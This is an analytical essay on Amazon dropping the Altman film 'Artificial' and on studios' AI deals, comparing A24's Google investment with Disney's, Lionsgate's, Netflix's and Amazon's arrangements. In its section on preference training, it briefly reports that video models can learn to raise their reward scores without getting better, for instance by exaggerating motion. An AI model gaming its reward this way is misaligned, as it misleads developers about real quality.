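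Ordinary commercial judgement remains a plausible explanation for Amazon's decision to drop *Artificial*. Critics had panned Guadagnino's previous film for Amazon, *After the Hunt*, and several other companies saw *Artificial* and declined it. Studios not owned by technology companies have also abandoned films late in production. Warner Bros. shelved *Batgirl* in 2022, when it was nearly finished and had cost about $90 million. That film remains unreleased, whereas Amazon let *Artificial* go to another company.

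Amazon's decision to give up the film completely is harder to explain. It had presumably already spent most of the $40 million, and its streaming service, Prime Video, needs films. If Amazon had merely found the film disappointing, it could have released it there after a short run in cinemas, or none. By selling it, Amazon recovered some money and took its name off the film. It seems more likely than not that the OpenAI investment played some part in the decision, but that is an inference from incentives and timing, which an email or a witness could still prove wrong.

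Netflix, A24, Warner Bros. and Focus Features all passed on *Artificial*, according to Ruimy, and the distributor Mubi came close to a deal on 22 June but backed out. On 30 June, the independent distributor Neon said it had bought the film after a bidding process, according to CP24's *OpenAI film 'Artificial,' dropped by Amazon, finds a new home with Neon* (2026). Neon took worldwide cinema rights and put the film on its 2026 slate, which made it eligible for the coming awards season, according to TheWrap's *Neon Plots Awards Push for Luca Guadagnino’s Sam Altman Movie ‘Artificial’*.

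The world premiere of *Artificial* was set for the New York Film Festival on 5 October, with a gala in London six days later, Screen Daily reported. The New York festival's artistic director, Dennis Lim, praised the film's "clear-eyed horror" and dark humour. ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) was less favourable, judging by its headline, and listed a December cinema release. On that schedule, audiences will see the film within about six months of Amazon's decision.

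A24's refusal of Guadagnino's film about Altman is weak evidence that technology money silenced the studio. A24 turned the film down in the same few days that it announced Google's investment, although it knew Guadagnino well from releasing his *Queer* in 2024. Josh Kushner, whose firm Thrive Capital invests in OpenAI, sits on A24's board. But Google competes with OpenAI and had no obvious reason to protect Altman, and nobody has reported that Kushner had any say in the decision. Warner Bros. also passed, while it was waiting for a takeover that Oracle's founder had backed. Many of the large film buyers can now be linked to an AI company. These links reveal little about why a particular buyer refused a particular film, but they do mean that fewer buyers are free of the conflict of interest.

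### Other films and series about the owners' own industry

Apple has faced similar accusations. The New York Times reported in 2020 that Apple had dropped a series about the gossip website Gawker after Tim Cook, then its chief executive, learned of it. Gawker had published stories about Cook's private life. In October 2023, the same newspaper reported that Apple and the comedian Jon Stewart had ended his current affairs series after disagreements, and that Stewart had told his staff that planned subjects involving China and AI worried Apple's executives. Stewart later said on air that Apple had asked him not to interview Lina Khan, then the head of a US agency that polices competition, for a podcast. This is only Stewart's account, but because it is firsthand, it is better evidence than most of what people have said about *Artificial*.

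An owner can also show favour through the films it buys. JoBlo's *Netflix and Focus Features pass on Luca Guadagnino’s Artificial* connects the case to the White House ties of Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and to a documentary about Melania Trump that Amazon released earlier in 2026. Amazon reportedly paid $40 million for the rights, as much as the whole budget of *Artificial*. Amazon said it bought the documentary because it expected customers to love it.

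The best counterexample is "Joan Is Awful", a 2023 episode of *Black Mirror* that Netflix paid for and released. In it, a streaming service called Streamberry uses AI to turn a subscriber's life into a humiliating drama without her meaningful consent. Streamberry looks like Netflix and has an imitation of its opening sound, and Netflix took part in the parody. Netflix also released *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary in which former employees of Google, Facebook and other companies attack the products they helped to build. This is weaker evidence because the film's main target is social media funded by advertising, a business Netflix was not in.

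Amazon's superhero series *The Boys* has for years mocked a giant corporation that manufactures heroes and controls what the public hears about them. An Amazon executive also originally approved *Artificial*, so the studio cannot have had a firm rule against critical films about AI.

These cases suggest that technology owners tolerate a good deal of satire when the company on screen is invented. Projects have run into trouble over real people and organisations with whom the owner had business or a grievance: Altman, Gawker, China and a regulator. "Joan Is Awful" mocks streaming harshly but names no partner whom Netflix needed to keep happy. The pattern is based on a handful of cases, and journalists are more likely to write about a cancelled film than about a critical one released without a fuss.

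The known cases probably understate how often owners' interests affect which films get made. The public heard about *Artificial* because it was nearly finished and had a famous director and star. If an executive turns down the next script about an AI company at the first meeting, there is no finished film to sell and probably no news story. Screenwriters may also learn not to offer such scripts to certain buyers. Nobody can count films that never got that far, so it is impossible to say how many cases are missing.

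### What an owner, a commissioner, a distributor and a small investor can do

Amazon could drop *Artificial* because it had paid for the film and owned the studio that was going to release it. Other kinds of involvement give a company less power, and Google's known position at A24 gives it relatively little.

| Role | Power over a film | Example | Does Google have it at A24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full owner | Hires and fires the studio's leaders, sets budgets, can cancel or sell any project it controls | Amazon at MGM | No |
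| Commissioner | Chooses which projects to pay for, and may negotiate approval of the script, cast or final edit | Apple with its original films | No report of it |
| Distributor | Decides when, where and how widely people can see a film | Neon with *Artificial* | Not for A24's cinema releases, though YouTube carries trailers and sells and rents films |
| Small minority investor | Votes its shares; anything more depends on its contract | Thrive Capital at A24 | Yes, with contract rights undisclosed |

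The same company often holds several of these roles. Amazon held the first three for *Artificial*, so one executive's decision was enough. The roles can also be split between parties. The Bond contract gave the producers more power than the owner, and Apple paid for its racing film *F1* but relied on Warner Bros. to put it into cinemas. A director with a guaranteed final edit can stop a commissioner from recutting a film, but usually cannot make a distributor release it.

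Google's stake in A24, probably 2% or less, is too small to choose a director or win a vote without other shareholders' support. The extra rights investors negotiate, such as regular financial information or a veto over a sale of the company, normally protect the value of their investment. A right to block individual films would be unusual, though Google's unpublished contract could contain one.

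If a director brought A24 a film about Google as harsh as *Artificial* is said to be about Altman, Google could not, on the reported terms, order A24 to turn it down. Google could complain to the founders, end the research partnership when the contract allowed, or decline to invest again. At present, A24 would lose little by making the film anyway, because it has managed without DeepMind's tools and has made a good deal of money from *Backrooms*. In a few years, if A24's films relied on software that only DeepMind could supply, the same complaint would be much harder to ignore.

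A24's managers might also turn the film down even if Google said nothing, because they wanted to avoid an awkward conversation with a partner. Outsiders could not tell this from an ordinary rejection. The argument over *Artificial* shows how hard that is even when dozens of people have seen the film. A24 has not publicly faced such a choice. The closest test would be for it to release something that portrays Google harshly, which the known terms do not prevent.

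Independent companies also matter to films they did not make. When Amazon gave up *Artificial*, the film needed a distributor willing to annoy one of the most powerful people in technology, and Neon took it on. The Department of Justice lists Neon and A24 among the smaller independents that compete with the big studios. If more such companies take money from AI developers, or come to depend on their tools, films like *Artificial* will have fewer potential distributors.

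## How the deal compares with other studios' AI deals

Brian Welk thinks A24's deal with Google is unlike Lionsgate's with the AI video company Runway or Disney's with OpenAI, while John Semley groups it with earlier deals. The announcements don't help much in choosing between these views, because Runway (2026) and Google each called their own partnership "first-of-its-kind". Comparing what each side provides is more useful, whether that is money, shares, characters, footage or filmmakers' time.

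### Licensing characters: Disney and OpenAI

In December 2025, Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year licensing deal for Sora, OpenAI's app for turning typed requests into short videos. Sora's users would be able to choose from more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters for their videos. Disney also planned to show some of these videos on its streaming service, build products with OpenAI's technology and give ChatGPT to its employees (Disney, 2025). Disney would invest $1 billion in OpenAI and receive warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later.

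Disney was therefore going to supply both the characters and the cash, which is unusual because the owner of a character normally gets paid for licensing it. The warrants may have been part of OpenAI's payment to Disney.

Disney never made the investment. According to sources cited by BusinessDay, the companies had not completed the agreement when OpenAI decided to close the Sora app, and no money had changed hands. *Disney cancels $1 billion OpenAI partnership amid Sora shutdown plans* cites a source who told Axios the same thing. It also quotes the caution in OpenAI's original statement that the deal was "subject to the negotiation of definitive agreements" and to board approval. Many people missed this caution. The following summer, Welk was still contrasting A24 with Disney's stake in OpenAI, which did not exist.

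OpenAI closed Sora first, which left Disney with no product to license its characters for, so the headline about Disney cancelling is also slightly misleading. Press reports suggest that OpenAI's decision surprised Disney. Two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that OpenAI had changed its strategic direction. In Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*, the lawyer Michael Traube similarly says that Sora offered limited upside and that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on productivity tools. He also thinks the two companies probably never settled their final terms.

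A24 runs a similar risk with Google. The reported terms don't require DeepMind to finish a tool, or to keep it running once directors rely on it.

On 9 November 2026, Disney announced a multi-year alliance with another partner, the software company Adobe (Manfredi, 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). Adobe's Firefly Foundry service produces generative models tailored to a single client. Disney's models are trained on its own material, including the attributes of its characters, its settings and its visual styles. Disney's theme park designers already use one to turn rough hand drawings into finished concept art.

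Adobe is also providing engineers and researchers to support Disney's productions, and its first projects with the film studios will be custom models for post-production and visual effects (Adobe, 2026). Of the major studios' deals, this is closest to what DeepMind has promised A24. But Disney is putting its characters and designs into the models from the start, while A24 has reportedly kept its material out.

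Within a year, Disney went from planning to let the public generate videos of its characters to building tools for its own staff. That gives Disney more control over the results but does not make the plan popular with artists. *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art* (Lang, 2026) contrasted Disney's spending on automation with its continuing layoffs.

### Customising a model on a studio's library: Lionsgate and Runway

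Lionsgate, the studio behind *John Wick* and *The Hunger Games*, signed a deal with Runway in September 2024. According to *Hollywood Embraces Video Generation*, Runway would fine-tune its existing video models on Lionsgate's productions. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on a small, chosen set of examples so that its output resembles them. Fortune (2024) reported that Lionsgate would be the only supplier of data and, at least at first, the only user of the resulting model. Runway declined to discuss the price.

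Lionsgate gave an AI company access to its library. A24's defenders have this kind of deal in mind when they stress that Google cannot access A24's library. According to Gizmodo, Lionsgate vice chairman Michael Burns told Vulture that the studio could remake one of its best-known series as anime, using only AI and a few hours' work, and then sell it as a new film.

Lionsgate has released nothing of the sort. In September 2025, TheWrap's *What Happened to Lionsgate’s Splashy Plan to Make AI Movies With Runway?* reported three problems:

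- Runway's model could do only so much by itself, and the agreement relied on it.
- Lionsgate had copyright concerns about its own library.
- Actors might have rights in new material based on their old performances.

A source gave TheWrap a fourth reason, saying the "Lionsgate catalog is too small to create a model", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Movie Studio Lionsgate is Struggling to Make AI-Generated Films With Runway* (2025). The source thought even Disney's catalogue would be too small, according to The Decoder's *Even Disney reportedly lacks enough data*. Lionsgate said it was still pursuing AI projects with other partners, and Runway did not comment.

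The claim that the library was too small is puzzling, because Lionsgate has more than 20,000 film and television titles and fine-tuning needs far less material than training a model from scratch. If Runway was only adjusting a model that already worked, the library should have been more than large enough. The complaint makes more sense if Lionsgate wanted something close to its own model, able to generate whole scenes or films from its library alone, as Burns's remark about anime suggests. The anonymous source may also have confused the two methods.

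Neither Lionsgate nor Runway has publicly credited a finished film or series to the custom model. In June 2026, Runway said the partnership had used its tools for planning shots, storyboards and final images, but it did not mention a model trained on Lionsgate's library. The custom model probably never became good enough for the job Lionsgate had in mind, though it may have had smaller, undisclosed uses.

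Runway made that statement while announcing a larger partnership on 11 June, eleven days before Google's announcement about A24. It confirmed that Lionsgate had taken an equity stake in Runway. Neither company disclosed the size of the stake, but Broadcast's *Short-form series in works that will tap US studio's IP* reported that Lionsgate invested no cash. Runway may have given Lionsgate the shares in return for access to the studio's stories, or to keep a well-known customer, but this is a guess.

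The companies also plan to develop new projects together, starting with a series of short episodes that combines Lionsgate's existing stories with Runway's models. They did not say which stories they would use or when the series would be released, according to TheWrap's *Lionsgate Takes Equity Stake in Runway, Will Mine IP for AI-Generated Shorts*. As of early December, there is no sign of it. The companies now call themselves "preferred" partners, which leaves Lionsgate free to work with others.

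Lionsgate has a reason to hurry that A24 doesn't. In August, the investment firm Anson Funds said that Lionsgate's shares fell every time an AI company released a new video model. Dina (2026) reported in *Lionsgate pushed to sell as market prices it as an AI loser* that the firm wanted the studio to prove the market wrong or find a buyer. A24 is not publicly traded, so it can experiment for years without investors marking down its value each time a competitor's model improves.

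### Buying the toolmaker: Netflix and InterPositive

Netflix bought its AI filmmaking technology outright. In March 2026, a week after giving up on Warner Bros., it announced that it was acquiring InterPositive, a company founded by the actor and director Ben Affleck. The whole 16-person team was to join Netflix, according to Netflix Junkie's *What Exactly Is InterPositive?*, and Affleck became a senior adviser.

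Netflix did not disclose the price of InterPositive at the time. Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Netflix had paid a smaller sum in cash and that the owners would earn more if InterPositive met certain targets. Netflix's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to the US financial regulator, records one acquisition in March for about $587 million, all in cash. TechRadar treated this as confirmation of the price.

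Netflix did not name the acquired company in that filing, but the match is a strong inference because Netflix spent $585.7 million on acquisitions in the entire quarter, too little for a second purchase of similar size. However, if $600 million was the most that Netflix could pay, only about $13 million was left for meeting the targets, which seems a weak incentive. Bloomberg's sources may have rounded the total or counted those payments differently.

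Netflix paid almost eight times as much for a 16-person company as Google invested in A24. It could easily afford the purchase, having received a $2.8 billion fee from Paramount in the same quarter because Warner Bros. had ended its merger agreement with Netflix.

InterPositive's models learn in two stages. First, Affleck's team shot footage on a soundstage, under conditions like those of a real production, and trained a model on it. In Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, Affleck says this model learned "visual logic and editorial consistency", meaning roughly how shots fit together and what must stay the same from one to the next. He says the team deliberately kept its datasets small and concentrated on filmmaking techniques rather than actors' performances.

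The second stage takes place on each film or series. The crew supplies the dailies, the raw footage from each day of shooting, and the software builds a model for that production, according to TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Production Startup*. Jon Peddie Research quotes Affleck describing this as "building a model from your own material." Filmmakers can then use the model to remove the wires from a stunt, reframe a shot, change the lighting or create a shot that the crew missed, Affleck said in a video that Michigan Public (2026) quoted.

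This approach avoids some of Lionsgate's difficulties. A production repairs its scenes with its own recent footage, so nobody has to work out who holds the rights to thousands of old films. Actors may still object if the software alters their work, but the altered scenes would be in a film they agreed to make.

If even Disney's catalogue is too small to train a leading video model, footage from one soundstage must be far too small. Affleck does not explain how InterPositive's models could work with so little. Its tools may need less footage because repairing a shot is easier than inventing one. Or the company may have built its models on top of a larger one that somebody else trained, in which case the critics' questions about other people's work would apply to Netflix too. Netflix did not specify which in its announcement.

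Affleck said he looked forward to giving "the broader creative community" access to InterPositive's technology. For now, only Netflix's creative partners can use it, according to Netflix Junkie.

The results of Netflix's purchase of InterPositive are still unclear. *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos described the results from InterPositive as "early days". In July, Netflix said that its partners had used generative AI on 300 titles so far that year, mostly in post-production, and that 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage in the documentary series *The American Experiment* had taken half the usual time and money. But Netflix was using generative AI before it bought InterPositive, so the purchase does not explain the 300 titles or the savings on the documentary.

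### Building in-house: Amazon MGM Studios

Amazon already owned a film studio and one of the world's largest cloud computing businesses, so it set up its own AI unit. Albert Cheng, a veteran entertainment executive, runs it as a "two pizza team", Amazon's term for a group small enough to share two pizzas. The Independent reported in February 2026 that most of its members are engineers and scientists, with a few on the creative and business side.

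Cheng said openly that the tools would cut costs. Sarandos was also direct about this with Netflix's investors, although he expected to spend the savings on more films and series. Scott Belsky of A24 Labs and Runway's co-founder Cristóbal Valenzuela both emphasize creativity instead, and Valenzuela says that serious studios do not see AI as "a cost-cutting tool". The difference may reflect their beliefs, but it also suits their interests. Amazon and Netflix pay for productions and have shareholders who like savings, while Belsky and Valenzuela have to win over filmmakers who fear for their jobs.

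Although the unit is in-house, it uses AI models from several outside companies along with Amazon's cloud service, according to Particle.news' *Amazon MGM Studios Sets March Closed Beta for AI Production Tools*. Amazon says it has safeguards to stop those models from absorbing what its productions generate. A24 has far fewer resources than Amazon, so it could hardly avoid using other companies' models and facing the same risk, with or without Google's investment.

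Amazon planned to let selected partners test the tools starting in March and expected to have results to share by May. Early participants included production companies run by the director Robert Stromberg and the actor Kunal Nayyar. Amazon does not appear to have published the results.

By June, the studio had also set up a GenAI Creators' Fund and approved several series. One was *Punky Duck*, by the filmmaker Jorge Gutierrez. He withdrew after people attacked him online for using AI, according to *Amazon's AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood* (Masunaga, 2026). Amazon said it respected his decision and would continue the fund.

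The loss of *Punky Duck* suggests a limit to what a technology company can do alone. Amazon had the studio, engineers, computers and money, but it still needed a respected artist willing to be seen using the tools. Google has even fewer film resources of its own, which makes a partner like A24 more useful to it.

### Investing in the studio: Google and A24

Google's deal with A24 differs most clearly from the others in that the AI company owns part of the studio. Disney planned to buy shares in OpenAI, and Lionsgate holds shares in Runway, so both studios stood to gain if the AI company did well.

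Google's investment gave A24 cash, which Lionsgate did not get from its stake in Runway. But Lionsgate will benefit if what Runway learned from it helps Runway sell its tools to the whole industry. The reported terms don't give A24 a share of what Google earns from tools that A24's directors helped design. If those tools are very successful, Lionsgate may have made the better deal, although its small stake in Runway could just as easily become worthless.

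Before Google's deal with A24, Meta had already given filmmakers early access to an AI model in exchange for feedback. In October 2024, Meta announced that it had let the horror producer Blumhouse and several directors, including Aneesh Chaganty and Casey Affleck, try its video model, Movie Gen, before any public release. The directors made short films with it and gave Meta their opinions. Meta did not announce any investment in Blumhouse. Google's project with A24 is meant to last longer and have a broader scope.

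| Deal | Who pays whom | What data moves | Exclusivity | Intended use | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disney and OpenAI | Disney planned to invest $1 billion in OpenAI but paid nothing | Planned: use of more than 200 characters | Never took effect | Short videos by fans | Over; OpenAI closed the Sora app |
| Disney and Adobe | Not disclosed | Disney's characters, settings and visual styles | Models are proprietary; other terms not disclosed | Concept art, post-production and visual effects | Announced in November; park designers already use one model |
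| Lionsgate and Runway | Price of the 2024 deal not disclosed; Lionsgate later got shares in Runway without paying cash | Lionsgate's library | Custom model for Lionsgate alone at first; "preferred" partners since June 2026 | First a custom model, now also short AI series | Active; no sign of a released series |
| Netflix and InterPositive | Netflix paid about $587 million | Each production's own footage | For now, Netflix's creative partners only | Repairing and completing shots | Part of Netflix; "early days" in July |
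| Amazon MGM's AI unit | Amazon funds it | Productions' material, with safeguards against outside models absorbing what they generate | Selected partners during testing | Faster, cheaper production | Active in June; no known test results |
| Google and A24 | Google invested about $75 million in A24 | Filmmakers' feedback; library and content data reportedly excluded | Non-exclusive | Research into new tools | Under way; no known results |

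### A different kind of deal, or an early stage of the same kind

Welk is right that A24's terms differ from Lionsgate's. Under the reported terms, A24 advises Google but doesn't share its films, while Lionsgate gave Runway access to its library. Disney and Netflix both feed their own material into their models. Of these current partnerships, only A24's reportedly excludes all of the studio's existing material.

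However, Google may have given up very little by agreeing to that protection. A24 had about 200 films and series in 2024, roughly 1% of the number in Lionsgate's library. If Lionsgate's 20,000 titles were too few to create a model, A24's 200 would be far too few. They could still help Google fine-tune a model to imitate A24's style, and A24's directors have good reason to want that ruled out. But Google could probably do without A24's titles, so the exclusion is weak evidence that it wants less from A24 than Runway wanted from Lionsgate.

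A24's material will also be harder to keep out of the work as it advances. General advice may be enough while researchers are deciding what to build, but a finished tool usually has to work on a particular film. For example, a storyboard application that keeps a character's face and costume the same between drawings must take in pictures of that character. Adobe's models need Disney's designs. Belsky has promised tools unlike prompted generation, and the best existing example, InterPositive's, depends on a production's own dailies.

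A24 could use a tool like that without giving its films to Google. Its own engineers at A24 Labs could run the software, or a contract could require Google to delete the footage and let the production keep any model trained on it. This is easier for Netflix, which owns InterPositive, because the footage stays within one company. A24 would need an explicit agreement. The reported terms deal with what A24 already has and do not show that it has such an agreement.

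The other studios' deals changed quickly. Disney's agreement with OpenAI ended within months. Lionsgate and Runway began with a custom model and were planning short AI series less than two years later. A24's agreement is supposed to last several years, and Google has said its goals will change, so the June 2026 terms are a poor guide to what the two companies will be doing in 2028.

The A24 deal differs in kind from the others in ownership, because Google is the only AI developer in these deals that has bought a stake in an independent studio. The difference in data, which matters more to A24's defenders, seems to belong only to the first stage. It could last, but only if A24 insists on it again once DeepMind has a tool that works better with A24's footage.

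## What Google DeepMind gains from a studio partner

Google has publicly named one benefit to DeepMind of working with A24, which its June post described as "invaluable feedback and guidance from leading artists". Unnamed sources told Screen Daily that the research would be "filmmaker-informed" and that A24 would play an active part in what DeepMind builds.

Feedback is a valuable return on Google's $75 million because companies that develop video models badly need good judges. A computer can test a program by running it, but there is no comparable test for whether a close-up comes too early or a room looks threatening enough. Developers have to ask people, and they learn more from people who know what to look for.

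### How a failed storyboard can improve a tool

Neither company has published its working method, so this example is only an illustration. A director planning a scene in which a brother and sister argue in a kitchen asks an AI tool for a twelve-frame storyboard. The sister's coat has a torn left pocket. When the camera faces the stove, the window is on the left of the picture.

1. The director looks through the frames and finds two mistakes. In frame 5, the tear has moved to the right pocket. In frame 9, the camera has turned around to face the door, so the window should now be on the right, but the tool has kept it on the left.
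2. An engineer records both mistakes, along with the director's request and a note on what the frames should have shown.
3. Researchers find out whether the mistakes are common. They invent several hundred scenes in which the camera turns around in a room, and count how often the tool puts everything in the right place. This gives them a test they can repeat. They also generate several versions of frame 9 and ask the director to pick the best and the worst, which gives them examples of preferred outputs.
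4. The researchers change something. They can train the model further on the director's choices. Or they can leave the model alone and change the interface, for instance by letting the director draw a floor plan that every frame must follow.
5. The director tries the kitchen again, then moves on to a dinner scene with six characters, where the tool will probably fail in some new way.

Someone without film training might have mistakenly judged frame 9 to be consistent with frame 1. The window is on the left in both frames, which looks right to anyone who isn't keeping track of the camera.

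Consistency is also much harder over twelve frames than over two. Suppose the first frame sets the look of the scene and each of the other eleven has a 95% chance of matching it. If the errors are independent, all the frames match only about 57% of the time. With a 99% chance for each frame, that rises to about 90%. A tool that looks excellent in a demonstration of single pictures can therefore still get nearly half of a director's storyboards wrong.

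Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Video Generation Models*, survey the methods for training a video model on people's choices. One method starts with pairs of videos that answer the same request. A separate reward model learns to score the videos so that the one people preferred usually gets the higher score. If *d* is the first video's lead over the second, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is:

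chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d))

The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, and a one-point lead raises it to 73% and a three-point lead to 95%. Developers then adjust the video model to produce videos that score higher, while penalising it for straying too far from its original behaviour. Another method, direct preference optimisation, trains the video model directly on the pairs and needs no reward model.

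Either way, the model learns the judges' biases as well as their good judgment. Li and colleagues describe research in which people comparing clips tended to favour the slower ones because they contained fewer visible errors. A model trained on those choices would make slower clips, which a director who had asked for a fight scene would notice at once. Models can also learn to raise their scores without getting better, for example by exaggerating motion.

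The survey contains some direct evidence that specialised judgement helps. General-purpose reward models did badly on anime, missing qualities such as drawing style and character consistency. Researchers got better results from a scoring system built for anime. General-purpose models may also miss qualities that matter in arthouse drama, though nobody has published a similar test for it.

A24's directors probably can't supply as many comparisons as training needs, since few would spend weeks choosing between clips. They seem more useful for finding failures that matter and deciding what counts as correct. DeepMind could then pay other people to make the comparisons. Whether the directors' choices and corrections count as training data is a separate question that is important to them as artists.

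### What Google had already done in film

DeepMind had already worked this way with another director. In May 2025, it announced a partnership with Primordial Soup, a company founded by Darren Aronofsky, whose film *The Whale* A24 had released in 2022. The two companies agreed to make three short films, each by an emerging director whom Aronofsky would mentor. The first, Eliza McNitt's eight-minute *Ancestra*, about a baby born with a hole in its heart, opened at the Tribeca Festival in June 2025.

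McNitt wanted one shot to travel through a human body and end in the womb. Such a path is hard to describe in words, so the team built a 3D model of the body, moved a virtual camera through it to make a rough version of the shot, and had DeepMind's video model Veo generate new footage with the same movement. *Behind "ANCESTRA"* (Mathewson, 2025) lists this among several capabilities that DeepMind developed to meet McNitt's needs. Another capability let the team add a generated newborn to live-action footage without changing the rest of the picture. DeepMind also fine-tuned an image model on reference pictures to keep the unborn baby consistent between scenes.

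Mathewson works at DeepMind and was promoting the film, but the account is specific about what McNitt wanted and what the researchers built in response. In another Google publication, *Building a community-led future for AI in film with Sundance Institute*, Lane (2026) similarly wrote that the film "forced our generative models to solve real-world production hurdles". This is the best evidence that a filmmaker's demands can change what DeepMind makes, but it is weaker evidence that the results work without DeepMind's help. The lab assembled its own team of artists, writers and researchers, who worked with more than 200 film professionals to make eight minutes of film. DeepMind's animated short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* has the same limitation as evidence.

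Aronofsky's reputation did not guarantee good results either. In January 2026, Primordial Soup's series about the American Revolution, *On This Day…1776*, began appearing on TIME's YouTube channel. IT Brief New Zealand's *Behind DeepMind & Darren Aronofsky's AI-led short film slate* (2026) called the series' clips "visually off-kilter" and said the voices did not quite match the animation.

Before A24, Google invested in Promise, a company that calls itself a studio and makes films and series with generative AI. The money came from Google's AI Futures Fund in May 2025, according to TheWrap's *Promise AI Studio Adds Google, Michael Ovitz as Investors*. The companies did not disclose the sum. Promise also agreed to build Google's AI into its production software and work with DeepMind researchers, according to Reuters' *Andreessen Horowitz-backed studio Promise partners with Google on AI, adds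 investors* (2025). A24, commonly described as Google's first studio stake, is therefore its first only among established studios.

More than a year before the A24 announcement, *Pioneering the Next Wave of Filmmaking with the Gemini API* (Byrne, Strompolos and colleagues, 2025) described Promise's prototype for making storyboards with AI. Directors uploaded hand-drawn characters and scene descriptions, and Google's Gemini model turned them into storyboards.

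Google's production initiative, 100 Zeros, is less concerned with research. Google and the talent and production company Range Media Partners use it to look for films and series to fund or co-produce. Google did not respond when Reuters asked about the initiative in May 2025, according to Arab News' *Google has launched new film and TV production wing, Business Insider reports* (2025), but it referred to "our 100 ZEROS initiative" in a 2026 post about a film competition. Gizmodo reported that one of the initiative's early projects was helping to pay for the marketing of the horror film *Cuckoo*. Neon, which later took on *Artificial* as its distributor, released *Cuckoo*.

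The Future Vision XPRIZE competition offered $3.5 million for short films and trailers imagining "an optimistic, technology-forward future". Google promised to help the grand prize winner turn a three-minute entry into a feature. The competition could support John Semley's concern about technology companies' influence on film better than the reported A24 terms do, because it gives filmmakers who want the money a reason to be optimistic about technology. But Google stated the theme openly, and entry is voluntary.

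A24 lets DeepMind test its tools with filmmakers who may not want to use AI, an opportunity these projects mostly lacked. Primordial Soup and Promise worked with Google because they wanted to make things with AI. A24 makes films on ordinary budgets and deadlines, whether or not they involve AI, and its directors can reportedly ignore the new tools. If a sceptical director keeps using a storyboard tool after the researchers leave, it is probably useful. DeepMind can also learn from a director who goes back to pencil and paper, since an enthusiastic partner might never have told it what was wrong with the tool.

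A24 also regularly makes varied films, from cheap horror to the expensive *Elden Ring*. Researchers could take a revised tool back to the same people on their next production and find out whether the changes had fixed the problem. This is an inference, because the companies have not named any film on which they are testing tools.

### Directors' habits

No Film School suggests a more commercial reason for choosing A24. If young directors learn to use Google's video models there, they may keep using them at larger studios, and makers of post-production software would then have to support Google's tools. Kane Parsons used the 3D program Blender for his YouTube series and then for a studio film, and Google would presumably like directors to do the same with its tools.

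There is good evidence that Google wants filmmakers to adopt its technology. Arab News, citing Business Insider, reported that one purpose of 100 Zeros was to increase adoption of Google's AI and spatial computing tools. Google gives participants in its Flow Sessions programme unlimited access to Flow, its AI filmmaking tool, while they make short films. Lane wrote that feedback from storytellers with early access to Flow had helped shape its interface, and these testers can also become users.

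The evidence from Google's funding of film training is more mixed. In January 2026, Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm, gave $2 million to the Sundance Institute, which supports independent filmmakers, to help train more than 100,000 artists in AI, or less than $20 per artist. Satter, in *Centering the Artist*, described Sundance's programme as "product-agnostic" and said it would help artists decide whether to use AI at all. Yet Lane's description of the curriculum includes scholarships for Google's own AI courses, so even a neutral programme can make thousands of filmmakers more familiar with Google.

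It is much less certain that A24 will get directors into a lasting habit of using Google's tools. Directors often have little say over which software a production buys, because editors, effects companies and producers make many of those decisions. Tools that take ordinary written instructions are also easier to abandon than editing programs that take years to learn. Directors would have a stronger reason to stay with Google if their characters, floor plans and unfinished scenes worked only in Google's software. Parsons, meanwhile, says he wants nothing to do with generative AI.

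### A24's reputation

The Next Web concluded that the deal's strategic value lies in making DeepMind the AI partner that filmmakers "choose rather than resist". Google did not say this, but its announcement praised A24 as "the industry's most filmmaker-forward studio". Google had an obvious reason to describe A24 that way, because a studio known for protecting directors is a better reference to show other filmmakers than one known for cutting costs.

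The angry response to the announcement shows how hard it is to transfer a reputation. Much of the anger was directed at A24, so Google may have damaged the reputation that made the studio attractive. But other groups Google cares about may react differently from fans. A producer at another studio, for example, might decide it's safe to meet with DeepMind because A24 trusts it.

The artists Google needs can still face public anger, and an A24 director could reasonably fear the treatment that drove Jorge Gutierrez away from Amazon's *Punky Duck*. The clearest sign that Google had gained legitimacy would be a respected A24 director publicly crediting a DeepMind tool with improving a film. As of early December, none appears to have done so. For now, A24's reputation probably gives Google little more than a better introduction to filmmakers.

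### Selling video models, Flow and cloud computing

Google's current general-purpose video model is Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, announced on 5 November 2026. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it can make clips of up to 15 seconds, up from 10 in the previous version. Users can change a clip through a series of written requests without starting again. Google says the model keeps characters, props and settings more consistent from shot to shot.

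The Omni family is newer than Veo. Google DeepMind's *Veo 3.1* still describes Veo as a specialised model for "cinematic video with audio". Ordinary users can access Omni through the Gemini app, Flow and Google Vids, though features vary by product and subscription. Developers and businesses can pay to use it through Google's API and cloud service.

Google has been marketing these products to professionals. Google's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* called the version before the current one "production-ready for professional use". When extending a scene, that version could use up to ten seconds of earlier footage, whereas previous models used only the final second. The change addresses a problem like the one in the kitchen storyboard, since a model that uses only the last moment of a shot can easily leave out things that were in the room earlier. Ten seconds is still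 much shorter than most film scenes.

The competition is strong:

- ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, introduced Seedance 2.0 in 2026, and Kuaishou, another Chinese company, makes Kling.
- Runway, Lionsgate's partner, sells video models.
- Black Forest Labs makes the FLUX image models. Martin Scorsese joined the company as an adviser in June and used FLUX to storyboard his next film, The Next Web reported.
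- Moonvalley's Marey model gives filmmakers control over camera movement and the paths of objects, according to IT Brief New Zealand.
- Adobe is both a rival and a customer, since it makes its own Firefly models and also offers Google's inside Firefly.

OpenAI has kept an interest in film since closing Sora by backing *Critterz*, an animated feature with a budget of less than $30 million.

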